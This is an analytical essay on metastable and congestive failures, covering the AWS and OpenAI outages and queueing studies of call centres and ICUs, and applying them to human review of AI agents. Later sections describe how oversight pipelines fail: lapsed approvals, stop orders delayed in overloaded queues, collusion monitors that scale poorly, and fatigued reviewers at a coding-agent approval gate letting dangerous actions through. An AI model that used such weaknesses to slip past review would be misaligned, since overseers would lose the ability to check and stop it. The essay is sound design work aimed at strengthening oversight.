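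Only the DWFM stage clearly meets the definition of a metastable failure. Five months before the outage, Isaacs and colleagues, several of them at AWS, had defined the term as "a self-sustaining congestive collapse", and Amazon's description of DWFM also uses the words "congestive collapse". In the week of the outage, Charapko told the University of New Hampshire that it would be no surprise if metastable failure had at least partly caused it, as Payette reported in *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage* (2025). But Amazon does not give the number of droplets, the length of a lease or the size of the queue, so outsiders cannot calculate how far DWFM was above its stable threshold, or rule out that it would have recovered by itself after many more hours.

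The health-check stage is harder to classify. Automatic failover amplified the damage, but the network settings were still late when engineers turned it off, so there was no chance to see whether the checks would recover under normal conditions. A similar loop did outlast its trigger on the gaming platform that Farahbakhsh and colleagues studied. There, a cluster manager was meant to keep a minimum number of servers active. When an active server failed to send its regular signals, known as heartbeats, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one. After several servers crashed, the remaining ones were so busy that they missed heartbeats too. The manager put them to sleep before their replacements had finished starting, so the replacements became overloaded and missed heartbeats in turn. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed servers had recovered.

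### The remedies Amazon announced

For EC2, Amazon said it would add tests of DWFM's recovery workflow to the scale tests it already ran. A scale test that starts with valid leases would not reproduce the conditions of 2:25 a.m., when the whole fleet needed attention at once. Amazon also said it would limit the work entering its network-settings system based on the length of the queue. Such a limit responds to a backlog even when new work arrives at a normal rate.

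Amazon promised a "velocity control mechanism" that caps how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks lead to failover. The cap limits the damage from false alarms even when nobody knows what caused them, but it also keeps some machines in service that really have failed.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues offer a different protection for their cluster manager. They keep the rule that removes silent servers but delay its effect, and prove that the oscillation cannot persist if:

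delay before removal > time to start a replacement + heartbeat timeout

If a replacement takes three minutes to start and the timeout is one minute, the manager should leave a server that has stopped sending heartbeats running for more than four minutes. Replacements then start before the manager removes anything, and once enough servers are active, the heartbeats resume and the manager has no reason to put more servers to sleep. This works even if the designer doesn't know that busy servers miss heartbeats. However, the proof assumes that overload ends as soon as enough servers are active, which may not be true for machines that also have a backlog to clear.

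*Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) accepts the cap as a reasonable fix but points out that it adds more automation to a system in which automation meant to improve reliability had just made an outage worse. It argues that companies should also invest in manual controls, such as the switch that turned off failover, and in staff who know how to use them. The original fault supports the concern about rare interactions. Howard said engineers might run a unit test a million times without seeing the sequence that emptied the address record. After the outage, his colleagues built a mathematical model of the system and found that the original design was correct and that later changes had introduced the fault.

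### Reopening a review queue

The DWFM failure has a direct counterpart in any review process where approvals lapse. Suppose the reviewer who decides ten cases an hour is responsible for 120 AI agents, each of which needs a new permission every 24 hours. That makes five renewals an hour, half the reviewer's capacity. Reviews then stop for a day, all 120 permissions lapse, and 120 requests are waiting when the reviewer returns. Each request describes the current state of an agent's work and goes out of date after four hours, when the agent submits a new one at the back of the queue.

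In the first four hours the reviewer renews 40 permissions. The other 80 requests then expire, and 80 new ones join the queue behind them. If the reviewer has to open each expired request to see that it is out of date, and this takes as long as a normal review, the 80 old requests take up the next eight hours. By then the 80 new ones have also expired. The reviewer works all day but renews nothing after the fourth hour, and the next day the first 40 permissions lapse again. This invented example shows how a queue that runs at 50% utilisation on an ordinary day can fail to restart.

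If the supervisor only emptied the queue once, the 80 agents would submit new requests, the reviewer would get through 40, and the rest would expire as before. If the supervisor also admitted only 30 agents every three hours, the reviewer would answer each request within three hours, and all 120 agents would have permission after 12 hours. A visible expiry time on each request would also help, because a person can skip an expired request in seconds.

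Amazon's other remedy, the restart, transfers less well to AI oversight. DWFM could discard its queue safely because the droplets were still there and it could check them again. Discarding an agent's request for permission is similarly safe, because the agent can ask again. But a flag on an action the agent has already taken may be the only prompt to review it, so if a manager deletes the backlog, nobody may ever do so. Emptying the queue also doesn't return tired reviewers to normal speed, the way a restart does for a DWFM host.

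Interrupted checks may also do more harm in AI oversight than they did in the Amazon outage. Droplets without leases kept their existing instances running and only could not take new ones, so the missing checks did little harm to work in progress. An oversight pipeline that fails closed may stop agents halfway through a task. If it fails open, some of the actions in the backlog may no longer be reversible when reviewers reach them.

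## A monitoring tool that passed its test and took down OpenAI's services

On 11 December 2024, a new monitoring service overloaded the servers that manage OpenAI's computing clusters. ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and the company's API, through which other programs use its models, failed or slowed badly for more than four hours. The service had passed a small test the day before, in which it used few resources. At full scale, the overload stopped engineers from removing it. The service monitored computers rather than the behaviour of AI models, so this was an infrastructure outage and not a failure of AI oversight. The same sequence could still occur with a check in an oversight pipeline.

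### A check whose cost grew with the cluster

OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters managed by Kubernetes, software that assigns programs to machines called nodes. Each cluster has a data plane, where nodes do the work users ask for, and a control plane, which administers the cluster. Requests to inspect or change the cluster go to the control plane's API servers. The data plane can mostly run without the control plane, but OpenAI's programs found one another through DNS, the kind of address system that also failed at Amazon, and DNS depended on the API servers.

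The new service was meant to collect detailed measurements of the control plane, as part of a push to improve reliability. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the service's configuration made every node run resource-intensive operations on the API servers, and these operations used more resources in larger clusters. In the large clusters, thousands of nodes ran them at the same time.

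OpenAI does not give the size of its test cluster or say exactly how the load from each operation depends on cluster size. If the load from one operation is proportional to the number of nodes, the total load grows with the square of that number. A production cluster of 5,000 nodes would then have 2,500 times the load of a test cluster of 100. If the API servers had the same capacity in both clusters, a service that used 0.1% of that capacity in the test would need 250% in production.

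Before the release, the engineers measured how much processing power and memory the service used in every cluster and adjusted its settings for each one. They did not measure the combined load that requests from all the nodes put on the API servers.

OpenAI had dealt with this type of load before. Its *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021) describes how engineers who ran its research clusters were careful about any API-server request that grew with the cluster, and tried to keep programs that run on every node from contacting those servers at all. They had already handled a load that grew with the square of the number of nodes and sometimes reached a gigabyte a second. The 2024 post-mortem does not mention that experience.

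### Cached addresses hid the damage

Each node kept a cache of recent DNS answers. When the API servers failed, programs kept using the cached addresses, so the services seemed healthy while the rollout continued. Over the next 20 minutes the cached answers expired. Programs then had to query the DNS servers for new ones, which multiplied the load on those servers and added to the load on the control plane.

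| Pacific Standard Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 December | The service works as expected in a staging cluster, a copy of the system used for tests |
| 11 December, 2:23 p.m. | Engineers merge the change and the automated rollout begins |
| 2:51 to 3:20 p.m. | The change reaches all clusters |
| 3:13 p.m. | Alerts notify engineers |
| 3:16 p.m. | Customers see the first minor effects, and engineers identify the cause |
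| 3:27 p.m. | Engineers start to move traffic away from affected clusters |
| 3:40 p.m. | The effect on customers reaches its peak |
| 4:36 p.m. | The first cluster recovers |
| 5:36 to 5:45 p.m. | The API and then ChatGPT recover substantially |
| 7:38 p.m. | The last clusters recover |

OpenAI's engineers knew the cause three minutes after the first alert, whereas Amazon's engineers needed 50 minutes in 2025. The first OpenAI cluster still took another 80 minutes to recover.

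### Engineers locked out of their own controls

The repair was simple in principle, because the engineers only had to delete the new service. But the instruction to delete it had to go through the API servers, which were too overloaded to process it. The engineers tried three remedies in parallel:

- They made the clusters smaller, which reduced the load on the API servers. If the load grew with the square of the number of nodes, halving a cluster would have cut it to a quarter.
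- They blocked network access to the Kubernetes administration interfaces, so that no new expensive requests could arrive.
- They added capacity to the API servers, so that these could work through the waiting requests and accept the fix.

Together, these measures gave the engineers enough control to remove the service. Because they did all three at once, it is unclear how much each contributed. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) points out that one of the measures could easily have made things worse, and that engineers have to take such risks during an incident.

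Facebook's engineers had a similar problem during a major outage in 2021. They could not reach their data centres in the normal way because the networks were down, and the loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages.

After the December outage, OpenAI promised "break-glass" access, an emergency route to the API servers that would work in any circumstances. Six months later, a routine operating-system update disconnected many of OpenAI's nodes from the network, and the company wrote that recovery took longer because it lacked break-glass tools for restoring their connections. The earlier promise covered the API servers, not the nodes' network connections, so the second outage does not mean that OpenAI broke it, but it shows that emergency access built for one kind of failure may not help with another.

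Kubernetes can also rank requests by who sends them. An engineer who runs large Kubernetes clusters writes on the blog ahmet.im that giving administrators' requests priority over those from automated programs helps "a little bit" in such an overload. The engineer did not know whether OpenAI used this feature or whether it would have been enough.

An oversight pipeline could lock people out in the same way. If an order to stop an agent waits in the same queue as the agents' routine requests, it will be delayed most when the queue is longest. A stop button that runs on the agents' cluster will likewise be slowest when the agents have overloaded it.

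### Whether the outage was metastable

Isaacs and colleagues name this outage and one at Amazon's Kinesis service as widely reported examples of metastable failure at its worst. They cite OpenAI's post-mortem of 11 December but do not analyse the incident, and its details only partly fit the definition.

A metastable failure has to outlast its trigger. Here the trigger was the telemetry service, which kept sending requests until engineers removed it. Recovery began as soon as engineers regained access to some of the control planes, according to OpenAI, and an ordinary overload would behave the same way.

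On the other hand, the overload kept its own cause in place. Huang and colleagues describe triggers that are hard to remove because the repair depends on the performance the trigger has degraded. In one of their cases, a restarted database server needed help from the remaining servers to catch up on missed work, but those servers were already carrying its share of the load. They list the inability to recover from a trigger among the reasons systems stay down, but their formal definition of a sustaining effect still requires the overload to continue after the trigger has gone.

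The DNS caches could have formed a loop that met this definition. Empty caches sent more queries to the control plane, and they could not refill while it was overloaded. The immediate recovery suggests that this loop was too weak to sustain the overload by itself, at least in the clusters that recovered first. Other clusters stayed degraded because many services tried to download what they needed at once, exceeded the limits and needed more manual work. That overload may have outlasted the telemetry service. It would count as metastable if failed downloads led to more downloads, but OpenAI does not say whether they did.

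The main outage is therefore best described as an overload with a persistent trigger, possibly followed by a metastable failure in some clusters. To fix an overload with a persistent trigger, engineers need a way to reach the cause and remove it. In a metastable failure, they must also cut the load or clear the backlog after the cause is gone.

### Why tests miss failures of scale

Surfing Complexity explains that all the software in such an outage can be correct and pass every functional test, yet still fail once some shared resource reaches its limit. Releasing a change to a small part of production first will not reveal a problem that occurs only under full load. The site ahmet.im reports a similar incident at another company that appeared only in its largest production clusters.

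A test environment is especially misleading when the workload grows faster than the size of the system. For example, a monitor might compare the messages of every pair of AI agents for signs that they are working together against instructions. It would make 190 comparisons for 20 agents and 499,500 for 1,000 agents, so 50 times as many agents would require about 2,600 times as much work. A team that tested with 20 agents and allowed for 50 times the work would have less than 2% of the capacity it needed.

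Delayed symptoms can also defeat a gradual rollout, because updating in stages limits the damage only if engineers wait longer between stages than the harm takes to appear. OpenAI's change reached every cluster within 29 minutes, and the caches could hide the damage for up to 20 minutes. ahmet.im calls 29 minutes a very tight window for a global change, and describes a practice of updating one region at a time with 30 to 60 minutes between batches.

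Waiting between stages of a rollout does not help if the checks cannot detect the fault. In October 2025 a faulty configuration spread through Azure Front Door, the service that directs traffic to many websites and applications. Microsoft explained that the failure appeared only after the step that caused it had finished, so the health checks passed at every stage. The system then saved the faulty configuration as its "last known good" copy, the version kept for recovery.

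Surfing Complexity notes that slower rollouts also have a drawback, because each stage gives a weaker signal of a problem, and engineers who notice the harm only at the end will find it harder to trace to its cause.

OpenAI's planned remedies address several of these gaps. It said it would monitor the control plane during every infrastructure rollout, release bad changes on purpose to see whether its systems detected them, and test whether the data plane could run longer without the control plane. It also planned to practice replacing a whole cluster quickly at regular intervals, which resembles the recovery test that Amazon announced a year later. Even a good set of tests covers few cases, so Isaacs and colleagues use simulation to decide what to test.

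### Parts that are stable alone but not together

Testing each part separately misses another type of fault, in which every part works correctly and the combination does not. Farahbakhsh and colleagues built their 2026 theory of metastable faults around this case. They give each part of a system a potential, a number that measures how far the part is from a good state. The potential is zero in a good state, and the part's own actions never increase it. For a server that can handle s requests per step and has Q in its queue, a suitable potential is:

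potential = max(0, Q − s)

A part is stabilising if its potential falls to zero and stays there whenever its surroundings behave well. A set of parts is compatible if each can settle once the parts that act on it have settled. A metastable fault is a cycle of compatible, stabilising parts in which each can raise the next part's potential or keep it from falling. The parts can therefore keep one another from settling.

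Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that a metastable failure requires such a fault, just as they proved in 2025 that it requires feedback. The fault alone, like feedback alone, is not enough, because parts in the cycle can also help one another settle. The outcome depends on scheduling, the order in which queues, timers and processors let actions happen. If actions that disturb the system keep coming first, it never settles.

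One of their case studies applies the theory to the database whose cache has lost its contents. The cycle involves three parts.

| Part | Potential | How it can disturb another part |
|---|---|---|
| Cache | Number of items missing | Has no answer, so the web server's requests stay open |
| Web server | Number of unanswered requests | Sends the database too many requests, and drops late ones without storing the answers in the cache |
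| Database | Queued requests beyond what it can serve in one step | Works on requests that the web server has already dropped |

Two scheduling rules turn this fault into a failure. The web server drops any request that has waited too long, and the database serves requests in order of arrival. While the backlog is growing, each request waits longer than the one before it, so once one request expires, all the later ones do too.

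Farahbakhsh and colleagues propose letting the web server choose a few requests at random and never drop them. The answers to these requests always reach the cache, which gradually refills and takes load off the database. This removes the fault itself without requiring a restart or turning users away.

The remedy is supported by an argument about a model. In the simulation of the failure, clients send 40 requests per step to a system whose database can serve 10. But the argument that the three parts are compatible assumes a lower load, one the database could handle without a cache. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call their method a modest first step and have not applied it to production code.

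They also acknowledge that designers often cannot find these faults in advance. In one incident they cite, an air-conditioning failure made a server overheat, and a thermal manager put it to sleep. The load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, so it overheated again. Few designers would have included temperature in a model of the system. When the fault is unknown, Farahbakhsh and colleagues recommend delaying disturbing actions until the stabilising ones have taken effect, as they did with the gaming platform's cluster manager.

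They do not discuss OpenAI, but its DNS and API servers resemble such a pair. When a DNS server requests fresh addresses in order to recover, its requests delay the recovery of the API servers it depends on. Testing either part alone would not have revealed the problem.

### A load test that became the trigger

Testing the real system at full load avoids the limits of a small test environment, but the test can cause the failure it is meant to find. The metastable failure at Twitter, in which garbage collection slowed a service and lengthened its queue, began with a routine peak-load test. Companies run such tests to expose weaknesses, and this service had been stress-tested regularly for years.

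Operators received an alert only when the request success rate fell below the service's target. They then shed load three times. Huang and colleagues found that the success rate was still falling when the load had returned to its pre-test level. Further shedding stopped the decline, but the rate stayed below the target until the restart.

To check the explanation, Huang and colleagues examined three ordinary days and found that longer queues coincided with more garbage collection, even among periods with similar load. They then reproduced the failure in a small program whose jobs each used about a megabyte of memory. Queue length and garbage collection stayed high after they reduced the request rate. At high request rates, even a short pause could trigger the failure, but more memory let the program withstand longer pauses.

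Similar incidents happened many times at Twitter, and engineers responded to whichever symptom they noticed. They sped up other services that were slow, adjusted memory settings when garbage collection took too long, and added servers when processors were busy. These changes helped the service withstand a surge as large as the one in the test, but a larger surge could still start the loop.

A manager who tests a review team with a surge of practice cases takes a similar risk. Keeping a private list of those cases makes them easy to withdraw if the queue fails to recover. At Twitter, though, cutting the load to its earlier level was not enough, so the manager might also have to clear part of the backlog or bring in rested reviewers.

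## Call centres and intensive care units, where congestion changes how people work

The simulated server in the earlier examples works at the same speed however long its queue is, but people do not. In a crowded emergency department, staff may slow down because they are treating several patients at once and sharing computer terminals, or hurry because the waiting room is full. Patients who wait too long may also need more treatment. Any of these responses can make a long queue longer. Operations researchers have shown that a queue served by people can have two persistent states, one good and one bad, with the same staff and demand. They have measured the responses in real hospitals and call centres, but the evidence for the two states comes from theorems and simulations.

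### Two balance points in one queue

*Service Systems with Slowdowns* (Dong, Feldman and Yom-Tov, 2015) extends the Erlang-A model, a standard model of a call centre in which calls arrive at random, a fixed number of agents answer them, and callers who lose patience hang up. In the extended version, service also slows down as congestion grows. If the slowdown is mild, the centre behaves almost normally, and the usual staffing rule needs only an adjustment. If it is strong, the centre alternates at random between good and poor performance, which the paper calls bistability.

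A small invented call centre shows why. Its ten agents can each complete six calls an hour when nobody is waiting, or 60 in total, and 50 calls arrive each hour. Each waiting caller lowers the team's capacity by two calls an hour, down to a minimum of 30 when 15 or more callers are waiting. A waiting caller hangs up after an hour on average, so the number of hang-ups per hour equals the number of people waiting.

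| Callers waiting | Calls the team can complete per hour | Hang-ups per hour | Total leaving per hour | Effect when 50 calls arrive per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 | The queue stays short |
| 5 | 50 | 5 | 55 | The queue shrinks |
| 10 | 40 | 10 | 50 | Balance, but any change grows |
| 15 | 30 | 15 | 45 | The queue grows |
| 20 | 30 | 20 | 50 | Balance, and the queue returns here |
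| 25 | 30 | 25 | 55 | The queue shrinks |

The queue tends to empty when fewer than ten callers are waiting, but with more than ten it tends to grow to 20, where enough callers hang up to make up for the calls that the slower agents no longer complete. The centre answers almost everyone quickly in the good state, while in the bad state 40% of callers hang up and the average time in the queue, by Little's law, is 24 minutes. Demand is the same in both states, at 83% of the calls the agents can handle at full speed.

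The second state disappears if the slowdown is weak. If each waiting caller reduced the team's output by only half a call an hour, hang-ups would more than make up for the loss and the queue would shrink from any length. A second state exists only if each waiting caller reduces the number of calls answered per hour by more than they add to the number of hang-ups, and if this continues as the queue grows until fewer callers leave than arrive.

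Larger centres stay in each state for longer. If the ten-agent centre varies at random in the way the Erlang-A model assumes, it takes a little under four hours on average to drift from either state to the tipping point. A centre ten times as large, with 100 agents, 500 calls an hour and a tipping point at 100 waiting callers, would take about eight years to reach it by chance from the good state and about three weeks from the bad one. A small team would therefore become overloaded and recover within a day, while a large one would probably need a shock to become overloaded but could then stay that way for weeks.

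Because of this difference, whether both call centres count as metastable depends on the definition. Jing Dong, one of the three researchers, later used the word in the title of a short article, *Metastability in queues* (2022). *Multiclass Queue Scheduling Under Slowdown* (Dong, Görgülü and Sarhangian, 2025) calls a system metastable if its fluid approximation has more than one stable equilibrium. A fluid approximation replaces random arrivals and completions with steady flows, as the table does. Both call centres meet that definition. Isaacs and colleagues instead require the system to take much longer to leave a state than to settle into one. Only the large centre clearly meets that requirement.

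### Staff who slow down and cases that grow

Congestion can lengthen service in two ways, which Selen, Adan and colleagues (2018), in *The snowball effect of customer slowdown in critical many-server systems*, call operator slowdown and customer slowdown. In operator slowdown, tired or distracted staff take longer over everyone they are serving. In customer slowdown, a patient whose condition worsens during a delay needs more care, which delays the patients behind, who then need more care too. Staff can return to normal speed once the queue is short, but a patient who got worse while waiting still needs the extra care even if the queue ahead has cleared.

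Selen and colleagues modelled the second effect with 15 servers, such as hospital beds. Customers who had to wait needed 40% more service than those served immediately. The system held 34.5 customers on average, compared with 10.8 if waiting had no effect. It still has only one stable state, because its servers could just keep up even if every customer needed the longer service. A system has two stable states when the longer service would push the load above capacity and something else, such as a full waiting room or people leaving, stops the queue from growing for ever.

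The best measurements of how cases grow while they wait come from *The Impact of Delays on Service Times in the Intensive Care Unit* (Chan, Farias and Escobar, 2017). The paper covers 57,063 patients who entered 19 facilities of one hospital network through the emergency department, 5,996 of whom went on to intensive care. Simply comparing waits with stays would mislead, because the sickest patients often get a bed first and also stay longest. The researchers therefore used the occupancy of the unit each patient was waiting for as an instrument, a variable that changes the wait and is assumed to affect the stay only through the wait. When that unit was more than 80% full, patients waited about two hours longer.

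Each extra hour of waiting was associated with a stay about 11% longer for patients with vascular conditions such as stroke, 32% longer for those with fluid and blood disorders, and 38% longer for kidney patients. These three groups made up less than a tenth of the intensive-care patients, and the vascular result is statistically weak. Six other groups, including the 2,203 heart patients, showed no significant effect, and the calculation for cancer patients produced no estimate. In the simple comparison, kidney patients who waited longer had shorter stays, so the kidney finding depends heavily on the instrument.

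An effect of this size would still change how many beds a hospital needs. Chan, Farias and Escobar imagine a unit that receives ten kidney patients a day, who stay about 61 hours each. It needs 26 beds to keep up, or 35 if every stay is 38% longer. Standard queueing formulas predict that with 33 beds, no more than 5% of patients would wait over six hours. But if waiting lengthens stays, a unit that size can fall behind and never catch up. In their simulation, the unit needed 37 beds to meet the same target.

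The stable threshold of Huang and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. If waiting can multiply the work by 1.38, a system is certain to recover only when its normal load is below 72% of capacity. The 33-bed unit would run at 77%, which puts it in the vulnerable state, even though its managers would see almost a quarter of their beds free on an ordinary day.

Evidence on how congestion affects the speed of staff is more mixed. Yom-Tov, Dong and Feldman, in *Staffing Service Systems with Load Dependent Service Rate*, found in call-centre records that the service rate fell as the queue grew. They add that callers as well as agents can contribute to such changes, so the records do not isolate the effect of staff fatigue. Batt and Terwiesch (2012), in *Docs Under Load*, found that average treatment time in an emergency department rose from about 3.2 hours to 3.9 as the waiting room filled,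 then fell to 3.3 when it was fullest. They concluded that crowding had both slowing and speeding effects. Cho, Bretthauer and colleagues (2019), in *Behavior Aware Service Staffing*, found both effects across a variety of hospital departments.

A pattern like the one in the emergency department would make a lasting bad state less likely, because staff regain most of their speed when the queue is longest. Whether that helps depends on how the quality of their work changes.

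### When hurrying makes the queue longer

Chan, Yom-Tov and Escobar (2014), in *When to Use Speedup*, model a service whose staff work faster once the number of people needing service reaches a threshold. Some of the people they finish with come back later, and hurried service makes this more likely. The amount of work the service faces, measured in the number of staff or beds it would keep busy, is:

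load = λ / ((1 − p) × μ)

As before, λ is the arrival rate, though here it counts only new cases, and μ is the service rate of one server. If a share p of cases come back, each server finishes cases for good at a rate of (1 − p) × μ. Hurrying helps if it raises this rate and makes congestion worse if it lowers the rate.

Under this rule, hurrying shortens the queue of the reviewer whose returns rise from 5% to 20% under pressure only if the reviewer makes over about 19% more decisions per hour, since 0.95 divided by 0.80 is about 1.19. If the reviewer normally makes ten decisions an hour, the queue gets longer at eleven and shorter at thirteen.

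Early discharge reduces crowding in a simulation with parameters that Chan, Yom-Tov and Escobar describe as inspired by an intensive care unit. Stays are 27% shorter and the return rate rises only from 6.7% to 9.7%, so the unit can permanently discharge about a third more patients per bed. The return rate would have to exceed 32% before early discharge made the unit more crowded.

The model has two stable states when hurrying lowers the rate of final completions and the threshold lies between the normal load and the hurried load. If the service starts quiet, it stays quiet because staff don't need to hurry. After a burst of arrivals, staff begin to hurry, and the extra returns keep the number of people above the threshold, so staff keep hurrying. If the hurried load is more than the staff can handle, there is no second stable state, and the queue grows without limit past the tipping point.

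The researchers simulated a service with two stable states, one with about 24 people needing service and the other with about 40. The service moved from the first state to the second after roughly 220 days in one run, but within days or much later in others. Their numbers imply that hurried staff worked twice as fast and that returns rose from 50% to 85%. In a second example, where returning customers had priority, returns among first-time customers rose from 5% to 70%. The service spent nearly five months in the bad state, mostly serving returning customers, before it recovered by chance.

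Returns on that scale are far from the figures inspired by intensive care. However, a smaller rise would be enough if hurrying saved little time. For example, staff who work 10% faster make congestion worse once returns rise from 5% to about 14%.

Evidence from hospitals gives some support to the assumptions of this model. Chan, Farias and Escobar cite work by KC and Terwiesch on a cardiac intensive care unit, where patients recovering from surgery had shorter stays when the unit was busy, which could raise their risk of readmission. In their own data on emergency patients who did not need surgery, Chan, Farias and Escobar saw little sign of hurrying, so the response varies between groups of patients even within intensive care.

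The formula also counts a case as a success if it does not come back. A harmful action that a reviewer approves in a hurry may never come back, so the return rate can be low even when reviewers are checking less carefully.

Where hurrying does help, queue length is a poor guide to whether a team has enough staff. In the model, the number of people needing service can settle at the threshold for hurrying, with staff hurrying part of the time. Adding staff then reduces only the number of hurried cases, and the unit looks just as busy. A manager who hires two more reviewers and sees no fall in the queue might conclude that the hires were wasted, even though reviews had become more thorough.

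### Whether people would let the bad state last

The manager of the 100-agent call centre is unlikely to watch a queue of about 200 callers for three weeks and do nothing. Managers call in extra staff, customers give up or try another day, and doctors decide who needs a bed most. These adaptations are a serious objection to the models, and in the ten-agent example fairly small ones remove the bad state:

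- Two extra agents would be enough, because even at half speed the team and the hang-ups would then clear more than 50 calls an hour.
- So would callers who hang up after an average of 40 minutes instead of an hour.
- So would a fall in demand of more than 10% whenever the queue is long.

Researchers have built such responses into their models. In *Controlling arrival and service rates to reduce sensitivity of queueing systems* (2021), the arrival rate can drop by a set proportion when the system is busy, and the service rate can rise or fall. Dong, Feldman and Yom-Tov recommend admission control, which turns some customers away to keep the service out of the bad state. In the example, refusing new callers whenever nine are waiting would keep the queue below its tipping point.

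Hospitals adapt to congestion in similar ways. Chan, Farias and Escobar list discharging patients early, sending ambulances elsewhere and placing patients in other units, and they found that patients were less likely to enter intensive care when it was full. These measures may be one reason a hospital rarely stays in the bad state that a model predicts. But they often shift the harm elsewhere, since a patient in a less suitable unit may recover more slowly and one who leaves intensive care early may have to return.

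Letting people give up does not fully protect a service either. Selen and colleagues and Dong, Feldman and Yom-Tov both found two states in models where waiting customers leave. Chan, Farias and Escobar object that it is unclear how the 2015 model's results apply where nobody leaves, as with patients who need intensive care. The call-centre example suggests that such a service would be more fragile. Without hang-ups, the call centre's tipping point falls from ten waiting callers to five, and beyond that the queue never stops growing.

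Triage, which means choosing whom to serve first, has mixed effects. *Multiclass Queue Scheduling Under Slowdown* includes an example with four servers, an urgent and a routine class of customer, and room for 30 of each. Urgent customers always go first. Each server's speed falls in a straight line as the number of customers in a class, x, grows:

service rate = μ − a × x

Here μ is the full speed and a is the speed lost per customer. With the values in the example, the fluid approximation has three stable states, with about 3, about 32 and 60 customers in the system. In the middle state, priority protects urgent customers while the routine queue stays full. In the worst state, both queues are full because service has become too slow to keep up even with urgent customers. Strict priority therefore limits who suffers from a moderate overload but does not prevent a total one.

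Dong, Görgülü and Sarhangian used hospital data to simulate admissions to rehabilitation, where delays lengthen some patients' stays more than others'. Their scheduling method is designed to prevent bad states later as well as shorten the current queue. In the simulation, it cut the average wait by almost 11 days compared with first come, first served, but by only 2.5 days compared with the hospital's actual record. If the simulation is accurate, staff were already ordering admissions far better than first come, first served would have, which supports the view that people adapt.

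### What would have to be true of a team reviewing AI agents

A review team can have a lasting bad state of this kind only if cases keep arriving when the queue is long. Callers hang up, but an AI agent that needs approval may wait indefinitely, and a flag on a finished action stays in the queue however long the wait. If agents go ahead without approval after a time limit, the queue stops growing because cases leave it, as callers do when they hang up, but each case that leaves this way is an unchecked action. A manager who counted only open cases would see the pipeline stabilise and miss the fall in its goodput.

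Delay must also reduce the team's capacity or add to its work by enough to use up the slack. A reviewer who can decide ten cases an hour and receives eight has no slack left after slowing by 20%, or when the average case takes 25% longer to review. Cases could grow this much if agents keep working while they wait, since the reviewer of a questionable change to a program would also have to examine everything the agent later built on it. If the agent stops until it has an answer, the case should stay about the same size.

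Hurrying lengthens the review queue only if the resulting mistakes come back to the same team and take more time to handle than hurrying saved. Errors that another department corrects, or that nobody finds, do harm without lengthening the queue.

Finally, the overload must outlast the team's ability to adapt. A call centre that closes at night starts each morning with an empty queue, but AI agents that work around the clock can add cases while reviewers sleep. Borrowing reviewers from another team helps only if that team isn't facing the same surge.

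A team can check some of this in its own records by plotting decisions per hour and the number of returned cases against queue length. The kidney patients show how such a plot can mislead. If reviewers take the hardest cases first when they are busy, those cases will have short waits and long reviews, and waiting could look harmless in the records when it isn't.

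## An approval gate for coding agents, where more requests can mean less safety

An overloaded person who approves an AI agent's actions can still decide every request on time but stop reading closely, which leaves the length of the queue unchanged. In a crowded hospital or call centre, by contrast, staff may slow down or hurry, and either response changes the length of the queue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models such a reviewer at an approval gate, where a coding agent pauses until a person agrees to its next action. In the model, sending every action to the reviewer lets more dangerous actions through than sending about two-thirds of all actions. The result comes from a simulation on scored actions, not from a study of human reviewers.

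### The guard and the tiring reviewer

A program called the guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a chosen threshold run immediately, and the rest go to the reviewer, so a lower threshold means more requests.

The data are 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. The paper's author labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, so 83 count as dangerous. Many are deliberately hard to judge. Deleting a folder of downloaded packages looks alarming but is harmless, while installing a new package may or may not be safe. When a language model labelled the same actions in three roles (cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance), agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The pragmatic role labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45,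 so what the simulation counts as dangerous depends partly on how much risk someone will accept.

The simulated reviewer catches a dangerous action with a probability that falls as requests add up:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further request until the 65th, and stays at 20% from there.

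A dangerous action can get through because the guard lets it run or because the tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the threshold sends more requests to the reviewer, so the guard misses fewer dangerous actions but the reviewer wrongly approves more. The simulation varies the threshold to find the share of requests to send for review that lets the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
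|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions get through when the reviewer sees all 125 actions, and about 35 get through when the reviewer sees only 80.

Ignoring reviewer fatigue reverses the advice. The paper sets a penalty of 50 for running an action that should be blocked, 5 for running one that needed approval, and 1 for sending the reviewer a safe one. If the reviewer never errs, the policy with the lowest total penalty is to send almost everything to review, because this guard cannot clear many safe actions without also clearing dangerous ones.

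The 64% figure is close to the share of dangerous actions in the test set, which is 66%. Most actions in ordinary coding sessions are harmless, so the safest share to send would probably be much lower for a real gate.

### How much depends on the fatigue curve

*Oversight Has a Capacity* acknowledges that its finding follows directly from the assumed fatigue. A short calculation shows that it also depends on the guard. If dangerous actions are spread evenly among the requests, sending fewer requests is safer when:

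share of dangerous actions still sent × average reliability over the fewer requests > average reliability over all requests

With a capacity of 25, average reliability is 64.5% over 80 requests and 48.5% over 125. A guard that sends only 80 of the 125 must therefore include at least 75% of the dangerous actions to avoid making the gate less safe. Picking 80 at random would include only 64% of them on average.

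Cutting requests from 125 to 80 also reduces the total attention the reviewer gives them, from the equivalent of about 61 careful reviews to 52. The safety gain comes from spending fewer reviews on harmless actions, so it depends on how well the guard can recognise those actions.

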